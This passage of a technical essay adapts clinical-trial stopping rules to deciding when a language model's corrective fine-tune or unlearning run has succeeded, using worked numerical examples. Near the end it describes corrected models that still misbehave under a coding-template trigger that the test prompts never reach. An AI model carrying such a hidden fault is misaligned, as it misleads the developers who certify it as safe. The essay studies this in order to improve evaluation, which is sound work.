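A developer could use SOLD to check whether a correction has damaged other capabilities, by comparing a checkpoint with the model before the correction. SOLD is less suited to deciding whether the correction is complete, because a fall in the bad-answer rate from 16 per cent to 8 per cent is a large improvement but still leaves the model far from the tolerance of 1 per cent.

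### A new null hypothesis at every checkpoint

In a training run, the bad-answer rate at each checkpoint t is a separate unknown, p_t, with its own null hypothesis that p_t ≥ 1 per cent. Answers from checkpoint 3 are evidence about checkpoint 3, so a tester can't simply add them to the answers from checkpoint 7, as a trial adds new patients to old ones.

Suppose a run is stuck, with a true rate of exactly 1 per cent at all ten checkpoints. The developer tests each checkpoint on 300 fresh prompts and stops at the first clean sheet. Each test passes with probability 0.049, so the chance of at least one false stop is

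1 − (1 − 0.049)^10 ≈ 0.40

In a trial with ten looks at accumulating data, the corresponding figure was 19 per cent. Trial boundaries assume that successive looks share data, which they do not here. For example, McPherson's threshold of 1.07 per cent for ten looks would give ten independent tests a total error of 10.2 per cent, about double the intended level.

The developer can still divide the allowed error among the looks, because the probability of at least one false stop is at most the sum of the probabilities at the individual looks. This holds whatever the checkpoints' true rates are and however their results are related. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, prove it for any list of candidate settings, each with the null hypothesis that its risk is too high. With ten looks and a total of 5 per cent,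 the developer can allow 0.5 per cent at each. A checkpoint that passes with no failures then needs 528 prompts instead of 299. Assuming that the ten tests are independent would reduce this only to 525.

The shares need not be equal. A developer who expects the early checkpoints to fail could allow 0.1 per cent at each of the first five and 0.9 per cent at each of the last five. Each of the first five would then need 688 clean prompts, and each of the last five 469. This is still alpha spending, but the thresholds cannot be loosened as they can in a trial, where successive analyses share data.

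*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) supports this with simulations of a monitor for a question-answering system that changes at intervals. When the monitor's error budget covered all the changes, the highest measured error rate was 4.01 per cent, below the budgeted 5 per cent. The paper attributes this to how the budget was allocated, not to independence between the periods. We found no study that applied alpha spending to an unlearning run or a safety fine-tune, so we have no direct evidence of how well it works there.

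### The first clean sheet

In the invented run, where the model does improve, the rule "stop at the first clean 300" seldom stops too early. Checkpoint 4 passes 0.2 per cent of the time and checkpoint 5 passes 2.7 per cent, so the chance of a false stop is about 3 per cent. But the rule stops at checkpoint 6 or 7 in only 28 per cent of runs. It goes past them in 69 per cent, and in 17 per cent it finds no clean 300 by checkpoint 10.

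The next table compares this rule with two that keep the total error for a stuck run below 5 per cent. All three use fresh prompts at every checkpoint.

| Test at each checkpoint | False stop if stuck at 1% (%) | Invented run: stops too early (%) | Stops at 6 or 7 (%) | Goes past 7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, none bad | 40 | 3 | 28 | 69 |
| 528 prompts, none bad | 5 | 0.2 | 8 | 91 |
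| 4,000 prompts, at most 24 bad | 4 | under 0.1 | 86 | 14 |

Requiring a larger sample with no bad answers controls false stops but makes overshoot almost certain. A model with a true bad-answer rate of 0.5 per cent is acceptable, but it will usually give at least one bad answer in 528. Allowing some bad answers in a much larger sample controls both errors.

Testing seven checkpoints this way would take 28,000 prompts, but the developer can stop testing a checkpoint at its 25th bad answer, because the checkpoint can no longer pass. A checkpoint that answers badly 16 per cent of the time reaches that point after about 156 prompts. Stopping early reduces the average total for all seven to about 11,500 prompts and leaves the error rates unchanged.

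### Testing saved checkpoints from the end

A developer who finishes the run and keeps every checkpoint can use *fixed-sequence testing* to avoid dividing the error. The developer tests the candidates one at a time, each at the full 5 per cent, in an order chosen before anyone sees the test results, and stops at the first failure. *Learn then Test* (2021) uses this method to choose settings for a trained model, and the method applies equally well to checkpoints.

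The procedure works because it stops at the first checkpoint that fails. If some checkpoints are uncorrected, it can't reach the later ones without first wrongly passing the earliest in the testing order, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent. The chance of wrongly passing any of them is therefore also at most 5 per cent.

The sensible order is to test backwards from checkpoint 10, where the correction is most likely to be complete. The developer then releases the earliest checkpoint that passed, because it has lost the least capability among those that passed. Starting from checkpoint 1 would be useless, since it would fail at once and no checkpoint would pass.

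With 2,000 prompts per checkpoint, a test at the full 5 per cent error allows 12 bad answers, while a test at a 0.5 per cent share allows only 9. In the invented run, testing backwards ends at checkpoint 6 or 7 about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent when the developer divides the error. However, testing backwards requires training to continue to the end.

The gain depends on steady progress. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends fixed-sequence testing for losses that move in one direction, but losses in real runs sometimes reverse. López-Ávila and colleagues saw some later checkpoints give more harmful answers than earlier ones, and Maini and colleagues saw forgetting improve and then worsen.

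Suppose the model relapses to 1.5 per cent at checkpoint 9 and recovers at checkpoint 10. Testing backwards would almost always halt at checkpoint 9 and pass only checkpoint 10, which has lost 4.2 points of capability. The guarantee against false stops still holds, but the result is useless. A partial remedy, from *Learn then Test*, is to start from several places in the order and divide the allowed error among them. With starting points at checkpoints 10, 8 and 7, each would get an error level of 1.67 per cent, and a relapse at checkpoint 9 would no longer stop the test from reaching the good checkpoints before it.

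### Pooling answers across checkpoints

Steady progress would also let a developer combine answers from different checkpoints during the run. If the rate never rises, a model that is uncorrected at checkpoint 7 was also uncorrected at every earlier checkpoint. The developer can then test a single null hypothesis for the whole run so far, that no checkpoint has yet reached the tolerance.

*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) uses this idea to decide when to stop training a model that learns to identify a hidden fact by choosing experiments. After each epoch t, the model attempts K new tasks that played no part in that epoch's training. Training stops when the average accuracy over all epochs so far reaches

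(1 − δ′) + (1/t) · √(2v · log(√v/η)), where v = 1 + (1 − δ′)t/K

Here 1 − δ′ is the required accuracy, and η is the permitted chance of crossing the boundary if no epoch has exceeded that accuracy. The final model probably meets the requirement if accuracy eventually stops falling and rises above the required level (Proposition B.12 in the paper).

This rule fits the invented run poorly because its average includes the bad early checkpoints. After checkpoint 10, the pooled rate of bad answers is still 3.35 per cent. If the true rate stayed at 0.3 per cent from then on, the pooled rate would not fall below 1 per cent until checkpoint 44. The paper acknowledges that the average can take a long time to catch up, and suggests training towards a stricter target than the one being tested.

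The boundary is also very loose when failures are rare. With a required accuracy of 99 per cent, 300 tasks per epoch and an η of 5 per cent, training could not stop before epoch 398 even if the model never made a mistake. A betting test needs only 299 answers, all of them correct, if the sceptic bets that there are no failures at all. The developer can also leave out the worst of the early answers by starting to pool at a later checkpoint chosen in advance.

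Neither change helps if progress reverses. Suppose that one checkpoint has a true rate of 0.1 per cent and the next relapses to 1.5 per cent. A sceptic who bets on 0.1 per cent and sees 300 clean answers at the first checkpoint has £15.10, short of the £20 needed to stop. Another 32 clean answers in a row at the second checkpoint would make up the difference, and the chance of getting them is 62 per cent. The test would correctly show that some checkpoint had reached the tolerance, but the developer would release the wrong one. If the sceptic started again with £1 at the second checkpoint, the chance of passing would be less than 1 per cent.

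Developers can't know in advance that a run will make steady progress, so it is safer to use pooled results to decide when to look more closely, and then to test the chosen checkpoint separately.

### When learning itself sets off the alarm

A monitor can also fail because its null hypothesis does not describe a learning system. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested a betting monitor on models that forecast quantities such as electricity use and traffic. A small additional model, the adapter, corrected the forecasts as new data arrived. The monitor tracked the adapter's errors and raised an alarm when a sceptic's wealth reached £20.

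The null hypothesis was that the errors were *exchangeable*, meaning that every order was equally likely. If that had been true, at most about 7 of 135 runs should have raised an alarm. All 135 did, some more than a thousand times, although nobody had tampered with the data. On artificial errors that were exchangeable, at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, then gave the whole system artificial data in which nothing changed over time, and all 60 runs raised alarms. They traced these alarms to the adapter's own learning. As its estimate of the noise settled, the error scores climbed from 90.2 to 96.1, so each new score tended to be higher than most of the earlier ones. When they held the estimate fixed, only 1 to 3 runs in 60 raised an alarm.

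On the real data, holding it fixed did not help, partly because each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 values used to score them. In an artificial test that changed only this overlap, the overlap raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 in 60 to 58 or 59.

These were forecasting systems, and fresh random prompts don't overlap in this way. But a corrective fine-tune is supposed to change the model, so a test of "nothing has changed" will eventually reject even when the training is working. The alarms could also do harm. In one run, the automatic response to them made the error at a critical moment about 12 times as large as it was without the monitor.

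Han and colleagues found that adaptation could also prevent the monitor from detecting a lasting change in the data. The adapter adjusted to the change within one forecast period, while the errors of the original, frozen model stayed high. A developer should likewise keep the original model as a fixed reference, since comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one can miss a slow loss of ability.

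### Why the null hypothesis must be "not yet corrected"

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, ICLR 2025) also tests for change, but with a tolerance. The test compares a model's outputs with those of a baseline version and raises an alarm if the two versions differ in behaviour, such as toxicity, by more than the tolerance. It limits false alarms even when the auditor checks continually.

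This test can help detect unwanted side effects of a correction. It can't show that the correction is complete, because its null hypothesis is that the behaviour has stayed within the tolerance. An alarm shows that the model has moved away from the baseline, but not whether it has moved far enough. If there is no alarm, the auditor may just have seen too few outputs.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug is about as good as an established one. In a *non-inferiority test*, the null hypothesis is that the cheaper drug is worse by at least a stated margin, and the researchers need enough evidence to reject it. For capability loss in the invented run, the null hypothesis would be that the model has lost at least 2 points.

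The choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a checkpoint scores 1 point lower than the original model, and on a tenth of the questions one of the two is right and the other wrong. The table shows what the developer would conclude at the usual 5 per cent level.

| Questions | Standard error (points) | Test of "no loss" | Upper bound on the loss (points) | Test of "at least 2 points lost" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
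| 1,000 | 1.0 | No significant loss | 2.6 | Not rejected |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | Significant loss | 1.8 | Rejected |

A developer who tests for "no loss" may therefore accept the checkpoint after 1,000 questions, when the loss could easily exceed 2 points, and reject it after 4,000, when the loss is demonstrably within the tolerance. A larger sample likewise lowers a model's forget quality score in TOFU.

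An *equivalence test* checks whether a value lies between two limits. Zhou and colleagues cite Donald Schuirmann's 1987 work for the standard form, which uses two one-sided tests. Equivalence testing suits unlearning because a passage can be forgotten too little or too much. In the earlier example, the passage went unflagged only when its loss was between 1.6 and 3.4. To declare success, the developer would have to reject both "the loss is at most 1.6" and "the loss is at least 3.4". Each test can use the full 5 per cent significance level, because at most one of these null hypotheses can be true and the developer must reject both.

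The same reasoning applies when stopping requires both a low bad-answer rate and a small capability loss. If either condition fails, its null hypothesis is true, and the developer has at most a 5 per cent chance of rejecting it at that checkpoint. The developer therefore doesn't need to divide the allowed error between the two conditions, but still has to divide it over the checkpoints. Requiring both tests to pass lowers power. If an acceptable checkpoint passes each test 80 per cent of the time and the results are independent, it passes both only 64 per cent of the time.

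### Using the same prompts again

Fresh prompts at every checkpoint are expensive, so a developer may want to reuse the old ones. Whether this is safe depends on what information from the test results is used in training.

If the test prompts stay secret and the only message that reaches the training team is "continue", the choice of prompts doesn't affect the sequence of checkpoints, so the prompts are still a fair sample for each model. The ten tests are no longer independent, but the chance of an error in any of them is still at most the sum of their error rates. The same 528 prompts can therefore be used for all ten tests, with an error rate of 0.5 per cent for each test and at most 5 per cent in total.

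Suppose the team uses the results of each failed test to choose between two learning rates. The first test has one possible model, the second has two, and the tenth has 512, for a total of 1,023. Because results on the prompts help determine which of these models are tested, the developer must divide the 5 per cent by 1,023 instead of 10 to cover them all. Passing then requires 988 prompts with no failures.

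If the team sees the failed prompts themselves, no useful guarantee remains. For example, say a model with a bad-answer rate of 5 per cent fails 15 of 300 test prompts. The team trains it on good answers to those 15, and the model memorises them. It now passes all 300 prompts, but its rate over all other prompts may still be 5 per cent. If the team had not trained on the test prompts, a model with that rate would have had a chance of about one in five million of passing.

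Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the general problem in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). When they repeatedly used the same held-out data to build a classifier for random labels, the classifier appeared to do better than chance on those data. Their remedy was to let the analyst use the held-out data only through an algorithm, which reports the training result when the training and held-out results roughly agree, and otherwise reports the held-out result with random noise added. For a corrective fine-tune, it is simpler to keep two sets of prompts. The team can freely study and train on failures from one set, and use the other only to decide when to stop.

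### What a stopping rule for gradient descent certifies

All the tests so far measure the model from outside. Aolaritei and Jordan (2025), in *Stopping Rules for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences*, instead use the training updates to calculate, after every step, an upper bound on how far the training still has to go. This bound holds at all steps at once with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, so the developer can stop as soon as the bound falls below a target.

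What "how far" means depends on the objective. If it is *convex*, shaped like a bowl with no false bottoms, the bound applies to the average gap between the loss so far and the lowest possible loss. The objectives for neural networks are not convex. For these, the bound applies to the average squared size of the gradient, the slope that each training step follows:

Ḡ_t = (1/S_t) · sum over steps s ≤ t of η_s‖∇f(x_s)‖²

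where x_s are the weights at step s, η_s is the step size, and S_t is the sum of the step sizes. A small value shows that at least one step along the way had a nearly flat slope. It does not show that the latest model is at such a point, or that the loss there is low.

The theorem requires an objective that is never negative. Adding a constant makes any objective with a lower bound meet this requirement, but the objective in plain gradient ascent has no lower bound, so the theorem doesn't cover it. NPO's objective has one, but its slope also flattens as its weight fades. A nearly flat slope can therefore mean that training has pushed the text far past its target.

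In safety fine-tuning, the opposite mistake can occur even when the slope is nearly flat. The model may have learned everything it can from the training examples and still misbehave on prompts unlike them. Dubiński and colleagues' corrected models kept some misalignment under a coding instruction after training on 10,000 ordinary conversations, and more precise optimisation on the same conversations would not have revealed it.

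Even as a measure of training progress, the bound is hard to use on a short run. It requires limits on how large and noisy the gradients can be and how quickly they can change, and nobody knows these limits for a large language model. It also divides by S_t, which is tiny when the steps are small. With a constant step size of 0.00001, a starting loss of 2 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound after 1,000 steps is at least 2,800, which allows an average gradient size of more than 50. Reducing the bound to 1 would take at least 2.8 million steps.

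## Rules for giving up and limiting harm, with a complete stopping plan

A developer can use the tests described so far to determine when a correction has succeeded. If a run goes badly, the developer has to decide whether to abandon it, either because success has become unlikely or because the damage has become too great. Trial statisticians have rules for both cases.

### Conditional power

A *futility rule* ends a trial that will probably fail. Many such rules use *conditional power*, the probability that the trial will finish with a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come. Let z be the z-score at information fraction t, and let θ be the average z-score that such a trial would reach by its end. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, derive the formula

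CP = Φ( (z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t) )

The first term is the evidence gathered so far, the second is the evidence expected from the remaining patients, and 1.96 is the boundary at the end of the trial.

Suppose a trial is halfway through and z is 0.5. If the company designed the trial for 90 per cent power, θ is 3.24 under the planned effect. The first half has contributed 0.35 to the final z-score and the second should add 1.62, for an expected total of 1.97. That is almost on the boundary, so the conditional power is about 51 per cent. If the current trend continues instead, θ is 0.71 and the conditional power is about 4 per cent.

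One compromise is *predictive power*, which averages conditional power over the effects that the data so far make plausible. The formula in *The SEQTEST Procedure*, a manual for the SAS statistics software, gives about 11 per cent here.

Ortega‐Villa and colleagues recommend basing the main calculation on the planned effect because the current trend is so variable. Their example is LUME-Lung 2, a trial that added the drug nintedanib or a placebo to chemotherapy for lung cancer. After 346 of 713 planned events (a worsening of the cancer or a death), the conditional power on the current trend was 10.3 per cent. This was below the trial's threshold of 20 per cent, so the monitoring committee recommended that the trial stop enrolling patients. Sixteen months later, the results for the patients already enrolled showed a statistically significant benefit (p = 0.0435). Under the planned effect,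 the conditional power at the interim look had been about 62 per cent.

Chance or a change in measurement may explain the reversal. At the interim analysis, the committee had only local doctors' judgements of whether a cancer had worsened, while the final analysis used those of central reviewers.

### Stochastic curtailment and beta spending

In 1982, Lan, Simon and Halperin, in *Stochastically curtailed tests in long-term clinical trials*, proposed ending a trial when its conditional power gives a clear enough answer, a method they called *stochastic curtailment*. For futility, the trial stops when the conditional power under the planned effect falls to a threshold Γ, usually 20 per cent or less. If the trial had a type II error of β without monitoring, the new type II error is at most

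β / (1 − Γ)

This is because, of the trials of an effective drug that fail under this rule, whether they stop early or run to the end, at least a fraction 1 − Γ would also have failed without it. The probability of failing without the rule is β, so the probability of failing with it is at most β/(1 − Γ). If β is 10 per cent and Γ is 20 per cent, the limit is 12.5 per cent, however often the committee looks at the data.

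The argument does not hold if the committee calculates the chance of success from the current trend, because the calculated 20 per cent is then no longer the real chance for a drug that works as planned. With six equally spaced looks, Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate a type II error of 30.6 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

*Beta spending* sets the futility boundary in another way. The statistician divides the permitted type II error over the looks, as alpha spending does for the type I error. Pampallona, Tsiatis and Kim (2001), in *Interim Monitoring of Group Sequential Trials Using Spending Functions*, use one function for each kind of error and adjust the maximum size of the trial as it proceeds. One popular family is

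β(t) = β · (1 − e^(−γt)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

where γ controls how early the trial spends its error. Take a trial with a total β of 15 per cent and four looks. When γ is −4, it spends about 0.5 per cent by the first look and stops there only if z is −1.06 or lower, so the drug has to look harmful. When γ is 2, it spends 6.8 per cent and stops at any z-score up to 0.28, even though the drug looks slightly helpful. To keep its power, the second design needs about 34 per cent more patients than the first.

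### Binding and non-binding rules

If a drug does nothing, some of the trials that stop for futility would have gone on to a false positive. A futility rule therefore lowers the type I error slightly, and a company could use this to justify an easier success boundary. The futility rule would then be *binding*, meaning that the type I error would exceed its limit if the committee ignored the rule. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues advise against this because committees have many good reasons to continue, such as collecting more safety data. With a *non-binding* rule, the success boundary is calculated as if the futility rule didn't exist, so the committee can overrule it.

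Committees sometimes overrule success boundaries too. *Over‐ruling a group sequential boundary* (Lan, Lachin and Bautista, 2003) showed that a trial that continues after crossing such a boundary can reclaim the type I error it has spent and use it at later analyses. With an O'Brien–Fleming type of boundary, this had a negligible effect on the final type I error and on power.

A developer who has divided the allowed error across ten checkpoints can treat any futility rule as non-binding, because giving up at checkpoint 5 leaves the last five shares unused and continuing uses them as planned. It would be a mistake to assign all the allowed error to the first five checkpoints on the assumption that a bad run will end there, and then let it continue.

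### Forecasting a training run

Conditional power is easy to calculate in a trial because the remaining patients receive the same treatment as the earlier ones. In a training run, each remaining checkpoint is a different model, so the developer has to forecast the training curve to calculate the corresponding quantity, the chance that at least one remaining checkpoint will pass.

In the invented run, the bad-answer rate is 1.2 per cent at checkpoint 5, and the true curve after that lies between halving at each checkpoint and staying flat. Suppose a checkpoint passes if it gives at most 16 bad answers to 3,000 fresh prompts. A developer who expects the rate to halve each time would put the chance of a pass within the next two checkpoints at about 99 per cent. If the developer instead expects the rate to stay at 1.2 per cent, the chance of a pass at any of the remaining five is below 0.1 per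 cent.

The current trend is especially misleading when a correction starts slowly. Suppose the rates at the first eight checkpoints of another run are 16, 15.5, 15, 14, 10, 4, 1.5 and 0.7 per cent. After checkpoint 3, a straight line through the results predicts 11.5 per cent at checkpoint 10, so the developer gives up on a correction that would have reached the tolerance at checkpoint 8. The early trend is also uncertain. With 3,000 prompts at each checkpoint, the standard error of the change from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 3 is about 0.9 points, nearly as large as the 1-point change itself.

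Pilot runs are a better basis for a forecast if they resemble the real run. Yu and colleagues found that one epoch moved the refusals a model had learned last only a fifth as far as those it had learned first. A pilot on the earlier refusals would have made the slower run on the later ones look hopeless.

### Treatments that start late

Immunotherapy, which prompts the patient's immune system to attack a cancer, can take months to have an effect. In trials, statisticians usually measure its benefit with a *hazard ratio*, which compares the two groups' death rates among patients still alive. A value below 1 favours the new drug.

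*Nivolumab versus Docetaxel in Advanced Non-squamous Non-small Cell Lung Cancer* (Borghaei, Paz-Ares and colleagues, 2015) describes CheckMate 057, a trial that compared the immunotherapy nivolumab with standard chemotherapy in 582 patients. The ASCO Post's *New Analysis of CheckMate 057* reports 15 more deaths in the nivolumab group than in the chemotherapy group during patients' first three months, so somebody who had judged the drug on those months alone would have wanted to stop. Yet after a year 51 per cent of the nivolumab group were alive, compared with 39 per cent of the chemotherapy group, and the hazard ratio for death was 0.73. The late benefit had time to show because the reported interim analysis came after 413 of the 442 deaths planned for the final one.

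*Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues, 2025) simulated a similar trial with 600 patients and a single interim look. It assumed a 90 per cent chance that the drug worked and, if it did, a 70 per cent chance that its effect would be delayed, typically by about four months. Regardless of when the look took place, 20 to 30 per cent of the simulated trials stopped for futility. When the look came with 40 per cent or less of the information collected, a high proportion of the stopped trials would have succeeded if they had continued. Stopping was more often right when the look came at 60 per cent or later.

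A cautious futility rule can still work when a treatment's effect is delayed. *NPH Futility*, a worked example based on a 2018 paper by Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin, describes a trial with 680 patients and a drug that does nothing for three months and then reduces the death rate by about 31 per cent. Without a futility rule, the power is 90.5 per cent. If the trial stops when the new drug looks worse than the old one after half or three quarters of the planned number of deaths, the power falls only to 88.4 per cent, and 60 per cent of trials of a useless drug end early. Under Korn and Freidlin's own rule, at least two thirds of the deaths seen so far must also have occurred more than three months after the patient joined.

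A bad interim result may still be right even when a delayed benefit is plausible. *Phase III Randomized Clinical Trial Comparing Tremelimumab With Standard-of-Care Chemotherapy* (Ribas, Kefford and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of another immunotherapy in patients with advanced melanoma. The trial crossed its futility boundary after 340 deaths with a hazard ratio of 0.96, but the researchers continued to follow the patients. After 534 deaths the ratio had improved to 0.88 but was still not significant (p = 0.127). At least 14 per cent of the chemotherapy group had received a similar immunotherapy in the meantime, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

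A developer can copy the waiting period by ignoring the futility rule until the point at which pilot runs usually began to improve. Early failures also matter less here than in a drug trial, where deaths before the drug takes effect stay in the final analysis and dilute the result. A model tested on fresh prompts at checkpoint 8 isn't penalised for its answers at checkpoint 3. Continuing a slow run uses computing time and may reduce the model's capability, but the developer can recover that capability by reloading an old checkpoint. The developer therefore has little reason to give up early unless computing time is very scarce.

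### Giving up on a run or on a method

Ortega-Villa and colleagues distinguish whether a trial is likely to fail from whether we would learn anything from the failure. ACTIV-4B tested drugs against blood clots in outpatients with COVID-19. The researchers expected 4 to 8 per cent of untreated patients to have a serious event, but only five events occurred among the 558 patients in all groups. They stopped the trial because it couldn't show whether the drugs worked. By contrast, a trial of the HIV vaccine AIDSVAX in about 5,400 people showed that the vaccine had little or no effect.

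A run may keep failing its test because the test allows too few bad answers for the number of prompts. Even checkpoint 7 would usually fail a test that allowed no bad answers in 528 prompts. Before blaming the training, the developer should calculate how often an acceptable model would pass.

If the test is adequate and the rate has levelled off at, say, 3 per cent, more steps with the same settings probably won't help. This conclusion applies only to that run, because a different learning rate can change the result, as it did for Chew and colleagues. To conclude that the method can't reach the target, the developer needs either failures across a reasonable range of learning rates, datasets and random seeds, or an argument about the method itself, for example, that deleting an output unit can't remove information from the hidden layers.

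A method can also do too much damage before it reaches a low bad-answer rate. The run then looks promising on each measure at some checkpoint, but no checkpoint is acceptable on both.

### Where to put a harm boundary

A harm boundary ends the run when measured damage is too great. In the invented run, the limit is a 2-point loss of capability, but measurements are noisy, so the developer must also decide what evidence should end the run.

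Suppose the developer compares each checkpoint with the original model on 4,000 fresh questions, with a standard error of 0.5 points as in the earlier example. The strictest rule requires a non-inferiority test at every checkpoint, and training continues only if the developer can show that the loss is below 2 points. Under the most lenient rule, training continues until the developer can show that the loss is above 2 points. The table uses the 5 per cent level for both and includes a simpler rule based on the measured loss alone.

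| The run ends when | Measured loss that ends it (points) | Runs ended before checkpoint 6 (%) | Chance of continuing past checkpoint 8 once there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss below 2 is not proven | 1.18 | 44 | 1 |
| The measured loss reaches 2 | 2.00 | 2 | 21 |
| A loss above 2 is proven | 2.82 | under 0.1 | 80 |

The first rule stops nearly half the runs before the correction is complete, although no checkpoint up to that point has lost more than 0.9 points. The third rule usually lets the run continue past a checkpoint that has lost 2.4 points. The second rule is a reasonable compromise for deciding whether to continue, because after a false alarm the developer only has to return to a saved checkpoint. For release, the developer should still require proof that the loss is below 2 points.

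### Two measures and several alarms

*Group sequential tests for bivariate response* (Jennison and Turnbull, 1993) presents interim tests for trials with two goals, such as showing that a new drug matches the existing one in both effectiveness and safety. The tests assess the two results jointly without merging them into a single score.

A merged score can hide whether a checkpoint is acceptable. In the invented run, adding the bad-answer rate to the capability loss would give 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 for checkpoint 5 and 0.8 + 1.3 = 2.1 for checkpoint 6, but only checkpoint 6 is acceptable.

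As we saw, a developer who requires success on both measures needn't divide the error between them at a given checkpoint. But when an alarm sounds if *any* of several abilities declines, each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer monitors five abilities, each of which has lost exactly the permitted 2 points, and tests each for a greater loss at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 per cent at one checkpoint and 92 per cent over ten, assuming independent errors.

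Dividing 5 per cent among all 50 tests solves this but makes each alarm very insensitive. With a standard error of 0.5 points, the measured loss in an ability would have to reach 3.5 points to set off the alarm. A true loss of 3.2 points would set it off at a given checkpoint only about one time in four. A developer who cares about many abilities may prefer to accept more false alarms and check each one with new questions.

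### A complete plan

We can now put these rules together for the invented run, in which only checkpoints 6 and 7 are acceptable.

1. Before training, the developer fixes the tolerances at a bad-answer rate of 1 per cent and a capability loss of 2 points, plans ten checkpoints and arranges to keep them all.
2. Each checkpoint answers 3,000 fresh prompts. If it gives 16 or fewer bad answers and has not crossed the harm boundary, training stops and it becomes the candidate for release.
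3. Each checkpoint also answers 4,000 fresh capability questions. If the measured loss is 2 points or more, training stops and the previous checkpoint becomes the candidate.
4. From checkpoint 5 onwards, the team reviews the run if a forecast from pilot runs gives less than a 10 per cent chance of a later success. The team may decide to continue.
5. The candidate takes one final test on sealed material that nobody has used before. If it fails, the developer doesn't release it.

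The developer would also watch the loss on the retain set at every step, since gradient ascent can ruin a model between checkpoints.

A model exactly at the tolerance gives 30 bad answers on average and passes the second step 0.37 per cent of the time. The risk of a false stop over ten checkpoints is therefore at most 3.7 per cent. Allowing 17 bad answers would raise the risk at each checkpoint to 0.7 per cent, above the 0.5 per cent allotted to each. The next table shows how the relevant checkpoints would perform.

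| Checkpoint | True bad-answer rate (%) | Chance of 16 or fewer bad answers (%) | True capability loss (points) | Chance of measuring a loss of 2 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.3 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 66 | 1.8 | 34 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 90 | 2.4 | 79 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 99 | 3.2 | 99 |

If the stopping rule is based only on bad answers, the run stops at checkpoint 6 or 7 in 68 per cent of cases. Adding the harm boundary reduces this to 42 per cent, because measurement error often makes an acceptable checkpoint look too damaged. The harm boundary ends the run in another 54 per cent of cases, and the developer accepts checkpoint 8 by mistake in the remaining 4 per cent.

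Rewinding one checkpoint recovers most of the runs that the harm boundary ended. The alarm usually comes at checkpoint 7 or 8, so the developer goes back to checkpoint 6 or 7. In 8 per cent of all runs it comes at checkpoint 6, and the developer goes back to checkpoint 5, which isn't corrected.

For comparison, suppose the developer uses a patience rule with the same 3,000 prompts per checkpoint, stopping the first time the number of bad answers fails to fall and returning the previous checkpoint.

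| Rule | Not yet corrected (%) | Acceptable (%) | Too much capability lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 8 | 37 | 55 |
| Success boundary alone | under 0.1 | 68 | 32 |
| Success and harm boundaries, with rewinding | 10 | 86 | 4 |

The patience rule does worst because it stops only when the bad-answer rate stops improving, and that rate is still improving after the capability loss has become too large. Some of the full plan's advantage comes from its extra 4,000 questions per checkpoint, but the success boundary also performs better than the patience rule with the same data.

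### The sealed test

The full plan's candidate is unacceptable about 14 per cent of the time, so the final test matters. If the test has 10,000 prompts and 20,000 capability questions, then to pass at the 5 per cent level the candidate must give at most 83 bad answers and have a measured capability loss below 1.63 points.

This test almost never passes checkpoint 5 or 8. But it passes checkpoint 6 only 61 per cent of the time and checkpoint 7 only 23 per cent, so the developer gets a releasable model in about one run in three. Checkpoint 7 rarely passes because its true loss, 1.8 points, is so close to the limit of 2. An 80 per cent chance of proving that its loss is below the limit would take about 155,000 questions, compared with about 12,600 for checkpoint 6. A developer who can't run a test that large would do better to look for training data that cause less damage.

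The sealed test is used once, on one candidate, so its 5 per cent guarantee holds however the developer chose that candidate. This means the developer could relax the earlier success boundary. If bad answers were the only criterion, allowing 20 in 3,000 would stop the run at checkpoint 6 or 7 more than nine times in ten. A run stuck at 1 per cent bad answers would then produce a false candidate about 30 per cent of the time, but the sealed test would reject nearly all of these. If the developer wants to be able to test a second candidate after the first fails, they have to divide the 5 per cent between the two tests in advance.

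### A fault that the prompts never reach

Suppose the run is the same except that the model gives a bad answer to 20 per cent of requests that include a code template, and the correction never reduces this rate. One real request in twenty includes such a template, but none of the developer's prompts do. Dubiński and colleagues found a much weaker fault of this kind in their corrected models.

On ordinary requests, the rates are the same as before. Over all requests, the rate at checkpoint 7 is

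0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 20 ≈ 1.5 per cent

and even at checkpoint 10 it is about 1.3 per cent. No checkpoint is acceptable any more. Every result in the plan stays the same, though, because neither the 3,000 prompts nor the sealed 10,000 include a template. The developer still releases a model in about one run in three, and every one of those releases is a false stop, in a plan that was meant to limit false stops to 5 per cent.

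Adding capability questions to the sealed test makes a wrongful release more likely. With 155,000 of them, the developer would release a model in about 64 per cent of runs, and every one of those releases would be wrong. But if one test prompt in twenty had included the template, checkpoint 7 would have given about 44 bad answers in 3,000 and would almost never have passed.
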